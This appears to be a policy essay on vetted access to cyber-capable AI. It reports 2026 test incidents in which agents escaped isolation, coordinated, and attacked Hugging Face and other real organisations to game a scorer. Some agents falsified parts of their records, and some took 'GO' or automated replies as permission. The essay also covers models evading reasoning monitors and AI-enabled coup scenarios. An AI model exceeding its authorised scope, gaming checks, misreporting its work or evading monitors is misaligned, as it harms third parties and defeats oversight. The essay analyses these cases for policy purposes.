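In its account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI named two ways the model could do severe harm to computer systems: malicious people could use it, or it could take unauthorised action itself. Vetting users addresses only the first. Unlike a cipher, an AI can pursue something its user did not intend, which makes it dangerous even when the user is honest (condition 4).

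### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI began testing how well several of its models could attack software. It started tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that each work through a task over many steps. It intended to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. The tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before, and some of the tasks turned out to be impossible.

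Agents stuck on these tasks found ways to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the episode for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents gained control of some of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

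OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the attack was pointless even as a way to cheat. Most of the agents had already worked out the answer they needed by a forbidden shortcut. But they acted as though an automated scorer would also check how they had got it, and OpenAI's scorer did not.

OpenAI lists looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack, whereas Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. Either way, the agents attacked another company for a test score. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

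The models write out their reasoning as they work, and these notes often show that the attack was outside the task. One agent called it "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another paused until a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission to resume. Some agents refused to take part.

A vetting scheme would have approved OpenAI as the operator, since it had built the models and knew more about them than anyone else. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company still missed several warning signs. An OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not understand what this meant. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

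### Incidents at Anthropic and AISI

The news from OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April, but nobody had noticed. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected the intrusions.

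Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic had a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security company it ran the tests with, and the models did have access. So they treated real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to misalignment.

That description fits the cause of the incidents better than it fits all of the models' behaviour. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in four runs that its target was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated, and its malicious software ran on 15 real computers. A newer research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real, but Anthropic rightly says that three incidents are too few to show that newer models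 behave better.

On 28 July AISI detected a similar problem in one of its own tests. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) puts the total at 19 actions.

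AISI's rate of ten in 122, about 8%, is not comparable with Anthropic's much lower rate. AISI's figure came from a single task, and its *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safety filters. The case matters more because the organization in charge was a government body whose job is to find such dangers before the public encounters them.

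METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Astra in simulation

AISI later used lessons from such incidents to build a simulation in which a model could attack software outside its assigned test without harming anyone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

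Rewriting the instructions to state exactly what was in scope did not stop all the attacks. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The agent that resumed its attack on Hugging Face after reading "GO" had made much the same mistake.

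AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. It might be more careful on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had mistaken the real internet for a simulation, so a model that attacks only when it believes it is in a simulation can still do real damage.

In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This result and AISI's can both be right, because AISI tested one kind of situation and OpenAI averaged over many. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

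The stakes rise as models become more capable. In December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost about $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a configuration error made the task easier than AISI had planned. Real company networks are often better monitored, but many are less carefully built.

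### Fewer systems under closer watch

Defenders of restriction can reasonably reply that even if vetting does not make an AI reliable, it limits how many such systems are running and determines who watches them. Anthropic could search 141,006 runs because it had kept the records. OpenAI could stop its test and lock away the weights of the model mainly responsible. If that model had been open-weight and running on thousands of strangers' computers, nobody could have done either.

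OpenAI also found that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the same software and standing instructions as ChatGPT. It calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made these estimates itself, after it knew what to look for, so they probably overstate somewhat how well its safeguards work.

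Those safeguards were missing because the operators were trusted. Developers and AISI had switched them off for a legitimate purpose, to see what the models could do. Vetted access similarly relaxes safeguards for customers. In Anthropic's test of its Red Team tier, for example, the classifiers blocked none of the model's attack operations. A classifier that stops a criminal from launching an attack may also stop the AI from launching one unasked, so removing it for an honest customer may also remove a protection against the AI.

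A provider can avoid part of this by loosening the filters on what a user may request while separately checking that the AI stays within the job. OpenAI has moved in this direction with GPT-6 Cyber, which checks in with the company more often during high-risk work. But such checks may get harder. OpenAI's tests suggest that models of Astra's class could evade monitoring of their written reasoning when instructed to try. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack also falsified small parts of their own records, in roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated.

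The number of approved users is also a poor guide to the risk, because one user can start many agents. If one run in 23,500 led to a break-in, as in Anthropic's records, 50,000 runs would produce about two break-ins, whether one laboratory or a thousand customers launched them. The true rate depends heavily on the task and the safeguards. An access list does not limit the number of runs unless the provider also caps it.

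### How trusted people fail

Condition 5, that those who hold or grant access do not abuse it, can fail even if nobody lied on an application. The mildest way it can fail is through carelessness. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular meant to connect the tests to the internet, but the tests were connected, and three organisations had intruders in their systems as a result.

Coercion puts an honest holder under someone else's control. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow "any lawful use" of its technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a later contract for intelligence work left out that phrase and barred use of the model on Americans' data. Anthropic had resisted with some success, but its resistance led to the "supply-chain risk" label and a lawsuit. A testing company with 20 employees would struggle to resist its own government for as long.

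Corruption is harder to predict, since a person may acquire debts or grievances after being vetted. An employee of an approved security firm could ask the model for a working attack as part of an authorised job, then sell a copy. The provider's records would show an ordinary request. They might help investigators trace the leak, but the buyer would still have the attack.

A change of government can alter the purpose of access even if the same people hold it. An agency may acquire a model to look for weaknesses in a hostile state's networks, and the next president may order the agency to use it on the opposition's. The officials who told the *Inquirer* about the ban on Americans' data said that the White House wanted the contract to be a template for other companies. That would spread a useful protection, but a future administration could ask to renegotiate it, and the public might never see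 the new terms.

### Exclusive access and coups

A coup normally needs many soldiers to obey and many officials to keep the state running, and any of them may refuse. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove much of this protection if it surpasses top human experts at tasks such as developing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and attacking computers. Forethought, the research organisation that published their work, thinks the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

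Davidson and colleagues describe three sources of danger. Leaders could replace staff with AI that is loyal to them personally instead of to the law or the institution. Someone could also build a secret, hard-to-detect loyalty into an AI that other people rely on, for example in the armed forces. Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest AI and use it to increase their power until they could take over. Davidson and colleagues say these people could be a project that gets ahead of all the others or a small circle inside the leading project.

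Vetted access aims to create exclusive access, at least for a time. Vetting could even make a seizure of power more likely if the officials and executives who run the scheme are the people best placed to attempt one. Howard's 2023 warning about licensing boards rested on a similar worry.

The argument concerns future AI, and no one has attempted such a coup. Current models come closest to the AI it describes in their ability to attack computers. Rivals have caught up with leading models within months, which would weaken a plotter who depended on having the best one. But a coup might take only days, and insiders have a model before the public does. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face, for example, was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

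By the same argument, success on condition 4 can make condition 5 more important, because an AI that reliably does what its user intends will refuse an unlawful order only if its makers have trained it to. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* adds that the plotter would also be in danger. Someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with the takeover and would have few people to control it, which would make it easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself.

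Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their strongest AI with several other parties. They ask governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Projects could share their AI without releasing it to the public. For example, a legislature's staff and an independent auditor might have the same model as the executive, so that no single office could find flaws or plan operations that the others had no means to understand.

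### Companies that choose the defenders

Coups are an extreme case, but companies that grant access already influence competition between security firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June 2026 that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security firms used to compete through their staff, data and equipment, and now they also needed the right model. If Anthropic admits only one of two rival testing firms, customers may conclude that the other does inferior work.

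Axios noted that selective access let both companies sell their strongest models while claiming to keep them from criminals, at a time when both were considering stock-market listings. This commercial interest gives them a motive to favour large customers, though it does not make their safety reasons false.

Anthropic's October rules set out published tiers and requirements, which leaves less room for favouritism. A firm that Anthropic refuses can try OpenAI, so neither company has complete control. But each still writes its own rules, judges applications and can withdraw access whenever it sees a breach.

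### The NSA as user and judge

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on 27 August 2026, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean using a company's service, running a copy on the government's own computers or testing classified networks. The difference matters for condition 5 because a company can record what an agency does on its service and cut it off, but may see nothing of what the agency does with its own copy.

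There is a reasonable case for the request, because an agency that protects military networks needs to know what an attacker with the newest model could do to them. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking and defence, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

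The NSA also attacks networks. It has reportedly been using Mythos experimentally to test American military defences and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian systems. Each time it finds a flaw in widely used software, it has to choose whether to report the flaw or keep it secret, the same choice it faced with the flaw that EternalBlue exploited.

AI also helps the agency read what it has collected. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) quotes David Imbordino, the head of the agency's cybersecurity directorate, as saying that AI would let it "triage so much more". A shortage of analysts has always limited how much intercepted material anyone could examine, which protected people without any law requiring it. As that limit weakens, people depend more on legal limits for protection. Kosiba said that humans would always check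 that the agency's use of AI complied with surveillance law.

The June executive order also has the NSA's director decide, in consultation with other offices, which models are capable enough to fall under the government's early-testing arrangement. The agency therefore helps judge models that it wants to use. It had a similar double role in the 1970s, when it evaluated DES. The order limits this power by forbidding a compulsory licensing scheme.

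Control over access affected the NSA as well. Parts of the agency temporarily lost Mythos 5 during the government's export dispute with Anthropic.

### Appeals, audits and laws

A right of appeal would help most with mistaken or unfair refusals. Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply, but reapplying to the same company is not an appeal. A hospital's security team, for example, would need a reason for the refusal, a deadline and someone independent to hear its case. The encryption rules that Bernstein challenged lacked the deadline and the independent hearing.

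Detailed reasons for a refusal could teach a hostile applicant how to pass next time, so an appeal body might have to review some evidence without showing it to the applicant. Appeals also correct only wrongful refusals, such as a hospital being denied access, because nobody appeals when a provider admits a criminal. An appeal would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

Outside audits can address dangers that an applicant never sees. The METR and Redwood inquiry is the best example so far. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, received about 1,300 transcripts, and formed their own view of the agents' motive. They accepted no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

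OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response. The company could also remove non-public information from the report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also noted the narrow range of dates covered. Wijk and colleagues said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by the report's findings, but admitted that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their drafting decisions.

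That candour makes the findings more credible, but it also makes the arrangement less credible. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called for the kind of access that America's transport safety board has after a plane crash, and for a law requiring it after serious incidents. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. With that access, investigators could have examined the training in which OpenAI says the agents' habits formed.

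Trusted users are harder to audit when they are intelligence agencies. In June Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems". Defense One (2026) reported that an editor at *The Economist* later relayed an official's claim that Warner had misunderstood a security test. The public cannot tell who was right. A civilian tester can publish more of its work. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) defended the government's testing centre, CAISI, partly because the centre had publicly compared American and Chinese models. The letter cited a newspaper report that the White House was reining in the centre.

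A statute could require both appeals and audits. It could also define what applicants must prove, what evidence justifies withdrawing a model and who decides. Such criteria would have been useful in June, when the Commerce Department cut off two models without a published test. They would also make favouritism easier to prove, because a refused firm could compare its treatment with a written rule.

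Laws on technology go out of date quickly, as the fixed key lengths of the 1990s did, so a statute would work better if it set the procedure and let experts update the technical tests. A new government can change a statute but usually has to do so in public, which is an advantage over a confidential contract or letter.

Such rules work on officials and companies that expect to obey the law. They offer little protection against someone who plans to overthrow it, which is why Davidson and colleagues also want several institutions to hold the strongest AI. Each additional holder gives a thief another place to steal it from (condition 2). Going from one holder to five may be worth that risk, since five well-guarded institutions can watch one another, but that argument is harder to extend to thousands of approved users.
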